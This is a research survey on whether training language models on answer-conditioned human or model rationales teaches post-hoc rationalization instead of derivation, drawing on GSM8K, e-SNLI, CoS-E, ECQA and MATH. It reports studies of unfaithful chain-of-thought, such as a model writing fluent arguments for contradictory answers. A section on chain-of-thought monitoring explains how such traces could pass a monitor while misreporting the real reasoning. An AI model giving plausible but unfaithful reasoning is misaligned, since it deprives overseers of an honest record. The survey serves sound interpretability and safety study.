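# Training on human rationales written after the answer was known

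## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Language models are programs that produce text, and developers teach them to solve problems partly by training them to imitate texts that work through problems. Many of those texts come from authors who already had the answer, such as annotators explaining a label that someone else chose, mathematicians writing up a solution they have found, or other language models given the solution in their instructions. Such a text may show how to reach the answer, or it may only defend an answer that its author got in some other way. Researchers therefore ask whether training on these texts teaches a model to justify answers instead of deriving them.

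A school math problem illustrates the difference. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 arithmetic problems with solutions in ordinary prose. In one problem, Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day. Yesterday she got 68 gallons in the morning and 82 in the evening, and this morning she got 18 fewer than yesterday morning. She sold some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. The task is to find how much she earned. The gold answer, the one the dataset records as correct, is $616.

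Someone who starts with only the question might write this:

> This morning she got 18 fewer, so 82 − 18 = 64. Yesterday gave 68 + 82 = 150, which makes 214 in all. Wait, the comparison is with yesterday morning, not the evening. So 68 − 18 = 50, and the total is 200. She has 24 left, so she sold 176. 176 × 3.50 = 616. She earned 616 dollars.

Someone who has already solved the problem and now writes it up would leave out the wrong turn:

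> This morning Mrs. Lim got 68 − 18 = 50 gallons. With yesterday's 68 and 82 she had 200. She kept 24 and sold 176, and 176 × 3.50 = 616 dollars.

And someone who received the figure 616 with a request to explain it might write:

> Mrs. Lim earned 616 dollars. At 3.50 dollars a gallon, she sold 176 gallons. Adding the 24 she has left gives 200, which is about right for three milkings, since yesterday's two gave 150.

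Only the person who wrote the false start didn't know the answer. The write-up is still a valid derivation, because every step follows from the problem and the steps before it, and a reader who had never seen the number 616 would reach it by following them. By contrast, the explanation that opens with 616 never uses the 18 gallons, and it could justify a wrong answer just as well. It would be equally convincing with 602 in place of 616, 172 in place of 176, and 196 in place of 200.

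A text is *answer-conditioned* if its author, a person or a model, already had the gold answer, and *answer-blind* if the author had only the question. *Post-hoc rationalization* means giving reasons for an answer after settling on it, when those reasons did not lead to it. An author who already has the answer may rationalize it but doesn't have to.

The style of a text also doesn't establish how it was produced. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) observes that people usually write up a solution after solving the problem informally, and tend to put conclusions before the supporting steps. In the paper's example, a model's text instead finds that angle A of a triangle equals angle B, then that B equals C, before concluding that the triangle is equilateral. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that models built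 for long reasoning also mark a change of mind with words such as "wait" or "alternatively". But a writer can add such words afterwards, as Du and colleagues' volunteers did when they put "But wait..." headings into a second draft of solutions they had already finished.

When the gold answer is wrong, deriving an answer and justifying the given one require different reasoning. In another GSM8K problem, which Cobbe and colleagues print as a sample, Tina has 36 cans of soda for six people. Half of them drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. That is 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 cans, so 14 remain. The printed solution adds 3 more cans to the total drunk, with no basis in the problem, and ends at 11. This may be a simple mistake; Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of their problems contain serious errors. A writer who derives the answer gets 14, but a writer told to explain 11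 has to account for the extra 3 cans.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

A *rationale* is a text, written by a person or a model, that gives reasons for an answer. A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. A *self-rationalizing model* is one trained to output both an answer and a rationale for it.

Models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The numbers inside the model, its parameters, determine how probable each possible next token is. *Supervised fine-tuning* takes a model that has already learned from a great mass of general text and changes its parameters so that it becomes more likely to reproduce chosen examples. For a question x and a rationale r made of tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, training lowers the quantity

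L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the parameters and p_θ for the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The better the model predicts each word of the example from the question and the words before it, the lower L becomes. What the author knew while writing appears nowhere in the formula.

Training on written-out solutions helps models solve problems. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. It solved 20.6 percent of the test problems when it wrote a solution first, and 5.2 percent when it was trained to give only the answer.

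People wrote the GSM8K solutions, but many newer collections contain traces from a large model. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes two of these collections, s1K and OpenThoughts. Training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model is called *distillation*. For instance, DeepSeek fine-tuned small models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The teacher and student may also be the same model, which then learns from a selection of its own outputs.

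*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of making that selection. The developer has the teacher attempt each problem several times and fine-tunes on the traces that end in the gold answer. When every attempt at a problem fails, developers commonly show the teacher the gold answer and ask for a trace that arrives at it. This trace also passes the filter for correct answers, because it ends in the gold answer.

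In such a case the gold answer is *privileged information*, which developers have when they prepare the training data but the student lacks when it answers a new question. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) argues that traces written with a solution in view are short because of that solution, so the student learns to imitate reasoning that assumes access to a solution it won't have.

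### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be convincing without being accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the now standard definitions of these two properties in language technology. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its output. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

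Suppose a model produced the tidy write-up of the milk problem after seeing Mrs. Lim's problem so often in training that it had memorized 616. Each step would be correct, but the write-up would be a false account of why the model answered 616. Validity depends only on the text, while faithfulness depends on how the text relates to the process that produced the answer. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human readers cannot judge faithfulness by an explanation's quality. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and a strict yes-or-no standard would fail nearly all of them.

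Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example in which the cause of an answer is known. A question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers: to be helpful. The experimenter inserts one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the answer changes to: to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer has to mention the secrecy. (Most tests of faithfulness use some such controlled change.)

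Human rationales are not a reliable standard of faithfulness either, even when the people writing them didn't know the answer. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) drew on psychological research to argue that people's reports of their own thinking can be highly inaccurate, and that everyday explanations always leave steps out. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) point out in *Teach Me to Explain* that annotators sometimes explain labels that somebody else assigned. In those cases, the explanation may not even reflect the annotator's own decision.

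Papers define "post-hoc" less consistently. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is fixed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls such a conclusion a pre-committed answer. Lanham and colleagues add that post-hoc reasoning need not be unfaithful, and that other reasoning can be unfaithful too. For example, a model might settle on 616 by internal steps and then write down those same steps, which would make its reasoning post-hoc but faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), by contrast, includes unfaithfulness in its definition, which requires that the steps justify a predetermined answer and do not reflect how the model decided.

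The looser definition seems better for measurement because it leaves open how post-hoc reasoning and unfaithfulness are related. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace, a common sign of post-hoc reasoning, on questions where they leaned strongly to one answer from the start, but that unfaithful traces were more frequent where the initial leaning was weak. "Post-hoc rationalization", as defined above, is narrower than "post-hoc reasoning" in the sense of Lanham and colleagues, since it covers only reasons that did not produce the answer.

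### Three claims

The claim that training on answer-conditioned texts teaches models to rationalize can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The accuracy claim is that a model trained on such texts solves fewer new problems than it would if trained the same way on answer-blind texts.

The habit claim is that the trained model states its answer early and then argues for it, even when nobody has shown it an answer. Lee and colleagues measure this with the *answer-first rate*, the share of traces in which the final answer appears within the first fifth of the reasoning. If pos(c) is the relative position of the answer's first appearance in trace c, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, then for a collection C

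AFR(C) = (number of traces in C with pos(c) < 0.2) / (number of traces in C).

Of the three milk texts, only the explanation that opens with 616 counts as answer-first. Being answer-first does not prove that a particular trace was written with the answer known. In Lee and colleagues' data, 26.6 percent of the answer-blind traces met the criterion, compared with 47.4 percent of the answer-conditioned ones, so the informative measure is the difference between the two rates.

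The faithfulness claim is that the trained model's explanations misreport why it gave its answers.

Accuracy can fall even when the training texts are answer-blind. In an experiment in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), models solved problems without being shown the answers, under an instruction to express no doubt. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct traces. On AIME24, a set of thirty competition problems, one model with seven billion parameters fell from 50 percent to 30 percent, and a larger one fell from 80 percent to 43.3 percent. The test is small (the smaller model lost only six problems), but all five models in the comparison got worse. Lee and colleagues found that training on answer-conditioned traces gave worse results than training on answer-blind ones even when the traces did not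 state the answer early. A model trained only on such answer-conditioned traces scored 8.6 points below one trained on answer-blind traces for the same problems.

The habit does not always reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues' answer-conditioned student was answer-first in 48.7 percent of its own traces on mathematics problems, against 36.5 percent for the answer-blind student, and it did much worse on those problems. On two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, the two students scored about equally. The answer-first rates come only from the mathematics problems, so these results show that a model with the habit can do as well on another kind of task, but not that it was answer-first there. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, also note that rationalizing need not reduce the accuracy or surface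 quality of a response. A model can also have the habit and be faithful, as when it writes 616 first and then reports the steps by which it did reach 616.

A model's reasoning can also be unfaithful when the answer comes last and the model has had no special training. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model produced a numbered argument that compared hemispheres and ended with the correct answer, no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it produced an argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

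Across 4,834 such pairs of questions, the share with a systematic contradiction ranged from 0.04 percent for one version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 13.49 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Newer models have since replaced both. Accuracy did not predict the rate well, since two Claude models with similar accuracy had rates that differed fourfold. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that the wording of a question may change which facts a model recalls, which could look like rationalization, but they also found signs of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began.

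### Why the reasoning has to be the real one

Only the accuracy claim matters to someone who just wants correct answers. The faithfulness claim matters to people who check a model by reading its reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend such checking as one safeguard among several, with an automated monitor that reads the trace and flags signs that the model intends to misbehave. They expect this to work best on hard tasks, where a model must use its trace as working memory, so at least part of the real reasoning has to appear in the text. On easier tasks the model can reach its answer without the trace, so the trace may look harmless however the model reached its answer.

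Korbak and colleagues also warn that training which directly shapes the trace could make it a less faithful record of the model's reasoning. They mean methods that reward a model for reasoning in an approved style, but fine-tuning on rationales shapes the wording at least as directly, because it trains the model to reproduce every word of the example. If this taught a model to settle on its answer first and then fill the trace with support for it, the monitor would be reading that support instead of the reasoning that led to the answer. A benchmark would reveal a loss of accuracy, but a trace like this could pass every check on its answer and its logic.

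## How people write explanations for answers they already know

A rationale's content depends on what researchers showed its writer and what they asked for. For the e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA datasets, researchers showed annotators the correct answer and asked them to explain it. The GSM8K and MATH datasets consist of worked solutions to mathematics problems. Researchers have also recorded people thinking aloud while they look for an answer, and those recordings suggest what the written explanations leave out.

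### Explaining an answer that someone else chose

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, added explanations to SNLI, a collection of 570,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair has a premise, a hypothesis and a label, which is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, showed them both sentences and the label, and had them explain why the pair was "in a relation of entailment, neutrality, or contradiction". For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" and the label contradiction, a worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

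Before writing, workers had to highlight the words they considered essential, then use them in the explanation. The highlighting rules varied with the label. For a contradiction, workers had to mark at least one word in each sentence, but for a neutral pair they had to mark words only in the hypothesis. Wiegreffe and Marasović list these rules among the dataset's quality controls, and Camburu and colleagues believed that the rules put annotators "into the correct mindset". The rules also meant that the label steered the explanation before workers began writing, and workers never had to decide for themselves which label was right.

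Some workers filled in a template, such as "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues searched for these explanations and replaced them with newly collected ones, about 11 percent of the total. They also graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62 percent overall, but 19.55 percent for entailment, where workers often gave only one of several required reasons or repeated the hypothesis. In an example from Tan, the premise describes men in green hats who appear to be attending a gay pride festival, the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival, and the explanation is "The men are attending the festival."

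The workers' individual habits probably matter too. Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), puts the average at 86 explanations per worker with a standard deviation of 403, so some people wrote far more than others. (The 2018 paper prints the average as 860, but with 6,325 workers that would come to more than five million explanations.)

The explanations usually reveal the label. When Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone, it was right 96.83 percent of the time. An explanation can fit more than one label. "A woman is a person" could explain both why "A woman is in the park" entails that a person is there and why it contradicts the claim that nobody is. But most workers phrased the explanation so that it pointed to one label.

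CoS-E and ECQA both explain answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) describe CoS-E in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. They showed Mechanical Turk workers the question, the choices and the correct choice, then asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" Workers highlighted relevant words in the question and wrote an explanation of at least four words. Each question got one explanation. One question asks why people couldn't understand a man after he got drunk, and offers lower standards, slurred speech and falling down. The worker wrote, "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking." This short explanation supplies the fact that connects the question to the answer.

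In the first version of CoS-E, 58 percent of the explanations contained the correct answer. Many also mentioned wrong choices, and Rajani and colleagues found that in these the workers had argued by elimination. They took this as a sign that many of the questions are difficult even for people. If so, some workers could rule out the other options but couldn't explain why the answer they were given was right.

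Annotators for ECQA had to write much more. In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021) worked with a private firm whose annotators saw the question, all five choices and the correct answer. For each of 10,962 questions, an annotator wrote a set of facts that support the right option, a set of facts that count against the others, and a paragraph that combines them. The paragraphs average about 50 words, compared with 7 for CoS-E explanations. Aggarwal and colleagues print both explanations for the question "Where is a frisbee in play likely to be?", whose choices are outside, park, roof, tree and air. The CoS-E worker wrote "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA annotator wrote that a frisbee is "a concave plastic disc designed for skimming through the air", so in play it is most likely to be in the air. The annotator added that a frisbee can be outside or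 in a park at any time, and on a roof or in a tree only after play.

This text includes background knowledge and rejected options, but no sign of doubt. Someone who didn't know the answer might well have hesitated, since a frisbee in play is usually outside and often in a park. The annotator only had to find a reason why those choices were not the intended one. The reasons against wrong options were also generally weaker than the reasons for right ones. Three judges rated the supporting facts fully satisfactory in 83 percent of the samples they checked, but the opposing facts in only 67 percent. For a question about what people do early in the day, where the right answer is "eat eggs", the annotator rejected one alternative with "Skydive is an irrelevant answer."

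### How much the rationales add

Raters can judge whether such texts tell a reader anything new. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, took 120 CommonsenseQA questions and showed raters the CoS-E and ECQA rationales for each, along with the correct answer. Three raters per question chose which of the two, if either, gave background knowledge that would help to answer it, and the majority decided. By this measure 85.8 percent of the ECQA rationales added something, against 30.0 percent of those from CoS-E. (These are the figures in the results tables of the published version. Its abstract and introduction give other percentages.)

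The raters agreed only moderately, so Sun and colleagues also tried a less direct test. For another 100 questions, they wrote rationales that only restated the question and its answer as a statement, such as "A human can find clothes at dress shop that aren't pants." They then asked raters which text, if either, they would use to explain the answer to someone without the necessary background. Raters preferred the ECQA rationale to the restatement for 73 percent of the questions. With CoS-E, they preferred the dataset's rationale for 3 percent, the restatement for 5 percent, and neither for 92 percent.

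One of the researchers also sorted all 1,221 rationales in the CoS-E development set by whether they revealed the answer and whether they added background knowledge.

| | Reveals the answer | Does not reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 82 (6.72%) | 59 (4.83%) |
| Adds none | 547 (44.80%) | 533 (43.65%) |

The rationales added nothing in 88.45 percent of cases. In the largest group, the text mostly rephrases the answer. One question asks where to find a cheap book, the answer is "discount store", and the rationale reads "discount shop retail shop". The texts that neither add knowledge nor reveal the answer include "This word is most relevant", which a worker could write about any question. This result is worse for CoS-E than the 30.0 percent from the first test. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, because the raters in the first test compared two texts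 side by side, while the researcher applied fixed categories.

A rationale can add knowledge and still reveal the answer. Raters found that ECQA rationales added knowledge far more often than CoS-E rationales, but also that 83.3 percent of them revealed the answer, compared with 43.3 percent for CoS-E. Other raters, who saw the rationale and the choices but not the question, picked the right answer 78 percent of the time for ECQA and 43 percent for CoS-E. Sun and colleagues found that every ECQA rationale explains the correct option before the others, which may be part of the reason. Writers can keep to that order only if they know the answer before they start.

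Both groups of annotators worked on the same questions and saw the answers, but they were different people, with different instructions and different checks on their work. Knowing the answer therefore can't by itself explain why most CoS-E rationales are so uninformative.

### Solving a problem and then writing it up

For GSM8K, the people who wrote the problems also wrote the solutions. Cobbe and colleagues hired freelancers, and later a data-labeling company, and told the writers "to explain their work as much as possible" in whatever style they liked. Writers could make up a problem or start from one suggested by a language model. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The writer multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, states that there are 12 cookies in a dozen, multiplies to get 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6 each.

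These writers invented the problems themselves, and nobody told them the answers. They may have chosen numbers that would come out evenly, and so known the answer before starting on the solution. But the problems take only two to eight easy steps, so they could also have worked out the answer while writing. Cobbe and colleagues don't report which they did. Either way, the solution is a derivation, and it even states how many items are in a dozen.

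Cobbe and colleagues checked every problem by having workers who had not written it solve it again. They repaired or discarded problems on which the final answers disagreed. The check compared only these answers and did not use the second group's working, which would have been written without knowing the answer.

The problems in MATH are much harder. For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, each with a step-by-step solution ending in a boxed answer. They credit the competition mathematics community with curating the material. According to *BRIGHT* (2024), members of that community post problems and solutions on a wiki named after Art of Problem Solving, a company that trains students for such contests. It is unclear how many of MATH's solutions came from that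 wiki, but they read as if their writers had already solved the problems.

For example, one problem gives positive numbers a and b with a > b and ab = 8, and asks for the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/(a − b). The solution begins by rewriting the fraction:

(a² + b²)/(a − b) = (a² + b² − 2ab + 16)/(a − b) = (a − b) + 16/(a − b)

The extra terms cancel because 2ab = 16, but they turn the numerator into (a − b)² + 16. A standard inequality then shows that the sum on the right is at least 2√16 = 8. The author also checks that some a and b reach this value, so the solution is complete. But the author doesn't explain why anyone would think of subtracting 2ab and adding 16, which is the only hard part of the problem. Someone who had to find that step might first have tried substituting b = 8/a or guessing values.

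MATH solutions sometimes include an option that is then rejected. One problem asks for the largest volume a right triangle can sweep out when rotated about one of its legs. The solution computes 600π for one leg, shows that the other gives only 8/15 as much, and gives 600π as the answer. Because the problem asks for a maximum, this comparison is a necessary part of the proof, not a record of a failed attempt.

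People make many mistakes when they attempt these problems. Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 MATH problems to solve in an hour without a calculator, and the students got between 8 and 18 right. One of the two who got 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and missed the other two problems because of arithmetic errors. People writing up a solution have no reason to include such errors, even when they took up much of the solver's hour.

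### Recording people before they know

Researchers can capture the attempt itself by asking people to say their thoughts aloud while they work. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four given numbers by arithmetic. Players know from the start that the result must be 24, but they have to find the route. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, for instance, a player might say that 8 times 4 is 32, and minus 8 is 24, but then the 7 is left over. After more attempts, the player might see that 8 divided by 8 is 1, 7 minus 1 is 6, and 6 times 4 is 24. A write-up would keep only the successful attempt. To include the failed attempts as well, Wurgaft and colleagues used software to turn the transcripts into graphs of each player's search. The software's coding agreed moderately well with human coders'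 work.

For *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), researchers wrote 30 problems that need no special expertise, including story problems and diagnosis problems, and recruited 240 people online to solve some of them aloud. After discarding recordings with no attempt at reasoning, they had 1,346 transcripts from 236 people, with a median length of 326 words. Only 507 of these, about 38 percent, end in a correct answer.

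Both teams collected these recordings to study reasoning, not to produce training data, and the second team compared them with traces from 15 models. One likely reason such recordings are hard to use for training is that there are so few of them. A developer who kept only the correct transcripts would have about 500 texts on 30 problems, whereas GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, each with a solution. Those 500 texts would still come from people who didn't know the answer when they started, and would include any false starts the speakers recovered from.

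### Explaining one's reasons afterwards

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who contributed much to the think-aloud method, argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report fairly accurately on what they are attending to at the moment. A later report relies on memory, which is incomplete, and the speaker may fill the gaps by inference. They also distinguished voicing a thought, which may slow a person down but leaves the course of thinking much the same, from explaining it, which makes the person think about something extra.

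A 2011 meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best supports this distinction. It pooled 94 studies that compared people who spoke while working with people who worked in silence. Simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, but describing or explaining one's thoughts tended to improve it. An instruction to explain, like the one the GSM8K writers received, may therefore change how people think as well as how much of their thinking they write down.

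In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. They argued that people asked for reasons instead offer plausible causes, much as an outside observer would. In their best-known demonstration, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the experimenters suggested it.

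Critics have objected to both the evidence and the conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that many of the effects show up only when an experimenter compares groups of people, so no single participant could have noticed them. They thought it better to ask when people have access to their own reasons than whether they ever do. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that the participants had to answer general questions about causes after the event, and their theory predicts that such reports will be poor. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right about their reasons. If people look from left to right and prefer each new pair whenever it seems at least as good as the one before, position affects which pair they choose, but their immediate reason is still a judgment of quality.

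These objections weaken the general claim but are consistent with a narrower one, that people can give fluent reasons for a choice they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed this in a 2005 study of what they called choice blindness. Participants saw two photographs of faces and pointed to the more attractive one. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most 26 percent of the switches. In many of the other cases they explained the choice without difficulty, and some cited details that only the face they had rejected had, such as earrings.

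This resembles the annotator's task in that the answer comes from outside and the reasons come afterwards. But the participants believed the choice was their own, and no answer about attractiveness is correct. An e-SNLI worker knows that someone else supplied the label and can check it against the two sentences. The question also differs, because the instructions for e-SNLI and CoS-E are to explain why an answer is right, not how the worker would have found it. A worker who gives a good reason has therefore done the job, even if that reason played no part in anyone's thinking. The findings about self-knowledge matter more when researchers treat such a text as a record of human reasoning, a hope that Tan finds behind much of the work on these datasets. Tan warns that people can also write explanations for wrong labels.

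### What to expect in the texts

When annotators are given the answer, their explanations are therefore likely to make it easy to guess, and to discuss the alternatives mainly where the instructions require it. These explanations should rarely express doubt, because the annotator has no decision left to make. Whether they add knowledge probably depends heavily on how much the researchers ask for and check. Solutions by people who worked out the answer themselves are likely to be much better as arguments, with steps that lead to the answer in order, but they will probably leave out the failed attempts and often the reason for trying the approach that worked.

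It is harder to tell how much of this comes from knowing the answer. A worker paid per item might also write only seven words to justify an answer they had chosen themselves, and textbook conventions would favor a clean solution even from an author who never made a wrong turn. The think-aloud studies don't settle the question, because they used different problems and recorded speech, which is looser than writing. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to give two groups of writers the same questions and instructions, but show only one group the answers.

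## What fine-tuning learns from a text written with the answer known

The training formula has no term for what the writer knew, so that knowledge can affect the model only through the text.

Write x for the question, r for the rationale and a for the gold answer. For each example, fine-tuning raises

log p(r | x) + log p(a | x, r)

where p is the probability that the model gives to a text. The first term grows as the model becomes more likely to write this rationale from the question alone. The second grows as the model becomes more likely to give the right answer after writing the rationale. A rationale can run to thousands of tokens and an answer to only a few, so most of the training signal usually comes from the first term.

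A writer who had the answer chose each word knowing both the question x and the answer a, but the model has to predict that word from x and the words before it. Often this makes no difference. In the tidy write-up of the milk problem, 68 − 18 = 50 follows from the question, so a model can learn to take such steps even if the writer knew they would lead to 616. But in the explanation that opens with 616, the model has to predict the answer before any arithmetic. Training on that text makes 616 more probable directly after the question, and a justification more probable after 616. On a new question, a model trained this way would have to guess a number and could then write a fluent justification for it.

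Even when a text leaves the answer for the end, its writer may already have known which steps lead to it. To reproduce the MATH solution described earlier, a model has to learn to subtract 2ab and add 16 without any stated reason for trying it.

Researchers who study learning by imitation call this problem the imitation gap. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates it with an agent on a line whose goal lies at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, but a student that copies the teacher without this knowledge steps left or right at random until it gets close enough to an end to see it. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove a general version for language models in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*. The student does best by matching the average of the teacher's choices over everything the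 teacher might have known, but this always leaves a loss equal to the information that the teacher's next word carries about what the student can't see. Peng and colleagues measure something similar, which is how much seeing the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about each next word of a rationale.

In mathematics the answer follows from the question, so a student model that could do all the work internally would have no such gap. The gap arises because the model has to write the number before working it out.

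### The reasoning as missing data

None of this means that writers should avoid using the answer. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat a set of questions and answers as data with a missing part, the reasoning in between. A model could write many different rationales for a question, and its chance of answering correctly is a sum over all of them:

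p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) p(a | x, r)

Statisticians call r a latent variable. Given the right answer, Bayes' rule tells us which rationales are likely to have led to it:

p(r | x, a) = p(r | x) p(a | x, r) / p(a | x)

This distribution is the *posterior*. It describes what the model writes when it works without the answer and gets the question right. A rationale has a high posterior probability if the model could plausibly have written it from the question alone and it tends to lead to the right answer.

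Training on samples from the posterior makes the right answer more likely. Suppose fine-tuning changes the model from p_old to p_new, and write p(r, a | x) for p(r | x) p(a | x, r), whose logarithm is the training objective. Then

log p_new(a | x) − log p_old(a | x) ≥ Σᵣ p_old(r | x, a) [log p_new(r, a | x) − log p_old(r, a | x)]

The right-hand side is the average improvement in the objective on posterior samples. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. So if fine-tuning improves the objective on these samples, the log-probability of the right answer rises by at least as much. Alternating between sampling from the posterior and fitting the model to the samples is a standard statistical method called expectation-maximization. The guarantee covers only the training questions.

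An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't directly sample rationales that are guaranteed to end in a given answer. TRICE, a method from Phan and colleagues, uses trial and error instead. It stores one rationale for each question. In each round, the model attempts the question without the answer in its prompt, and if the attempt ends in the gold answer, the new rationale replaces the stored one. The model then trains on the stored rationales that are correct. The first rationales may come from a prompt that includes the answer, but after that TRICE uses the answer only to check the model's attempts. If the model gets a question right one time in a thousand, TRICE needs about a thousand attempts for each new rationale.

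Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on GSM8K with Google's PaLM 2-M, tuning a learned prompt rather than the model's parameters. The model solved 74.7 percent of the test problems after TRICE, and 58.6 percent after the same kind of tuning on the human-written solutions. A simpler method, which samples several attempts per question and trains on the correct ones, reached 77.9 percent. Phan and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that ordinary fine-tuning puts "more weight on style than substance", because specifying the wording of an argument takes far more information than specifying the argument. Since the comparison replaces a human writer with the model, it doesn't show whether knowing the answer harmed the human solutions.

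### Writers who depart from the posterior

Papers on this subject use similar notation for two different distributions. Lee and colleagues write P(c | q, a) for the distribution of traces a model produces when its prompt contains the answer, and contrast it with the distribution of traces the model produces without seeing the answer. *RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of expression for the posterior from Bayes' rule and proves that this posterior favors better rationales. It then obtains its rationales by putting the answer in the prompt and asking for a monologue that reads like a first encounter with the problem.

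But a model that has seen the answer won't necessarily write texts with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. It may well write a text that it would almost never have written without the answer, and such a text has a low posterior probability even if it reads smoothly. By the definition above, Lee and colleagues' answer-blind traces are the ones close to the posterior, because the model wrote them from the question alone and the researchers kept only the correct ones. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) is more cautious than Lin and colleagues. It starts with a model that gets the answer as a hint, treats this as only a first approximation to the posterior, and then improves it by training.

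Phan and colleagues trained a writer that could see the answer, and tried to correct for this by weighting each rationale by its probability under the model without the answer divided by its probability under the writer. For most rationales this ratio shrinks as the text gets longer, so short texts got the largest weights, and training sometimes ended with empty rationales. More careful tuning avoided that, but then the writer learned to produce the reasoning much as the model without the answer would and insert the right answer at the end, whether or not it fit. In one run, its wording differed from that of the model without the answer by only 0.61 nats (a unit of information) up to the final-answer section, and by 42.5 nats within it. Texts whose answer doesn't fit the reasoning have almost no posterior probability, since reasoning that leads to one number rarely ends by stating another.

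Some models can come closer to sampling the posterior directly. Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used models that learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text. They put the gold answer at the end and let the model fill in the reasoning before it. They compared this with giving the answer as a hint, using 1,000 GSM8K questions that one version of the model had failed. GPT-4o, acting as judge, accepted 33.9 percent of the base model's filled-in texts and 13.5 percent of its hinted ones. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 44.1 and 37.0 percent.

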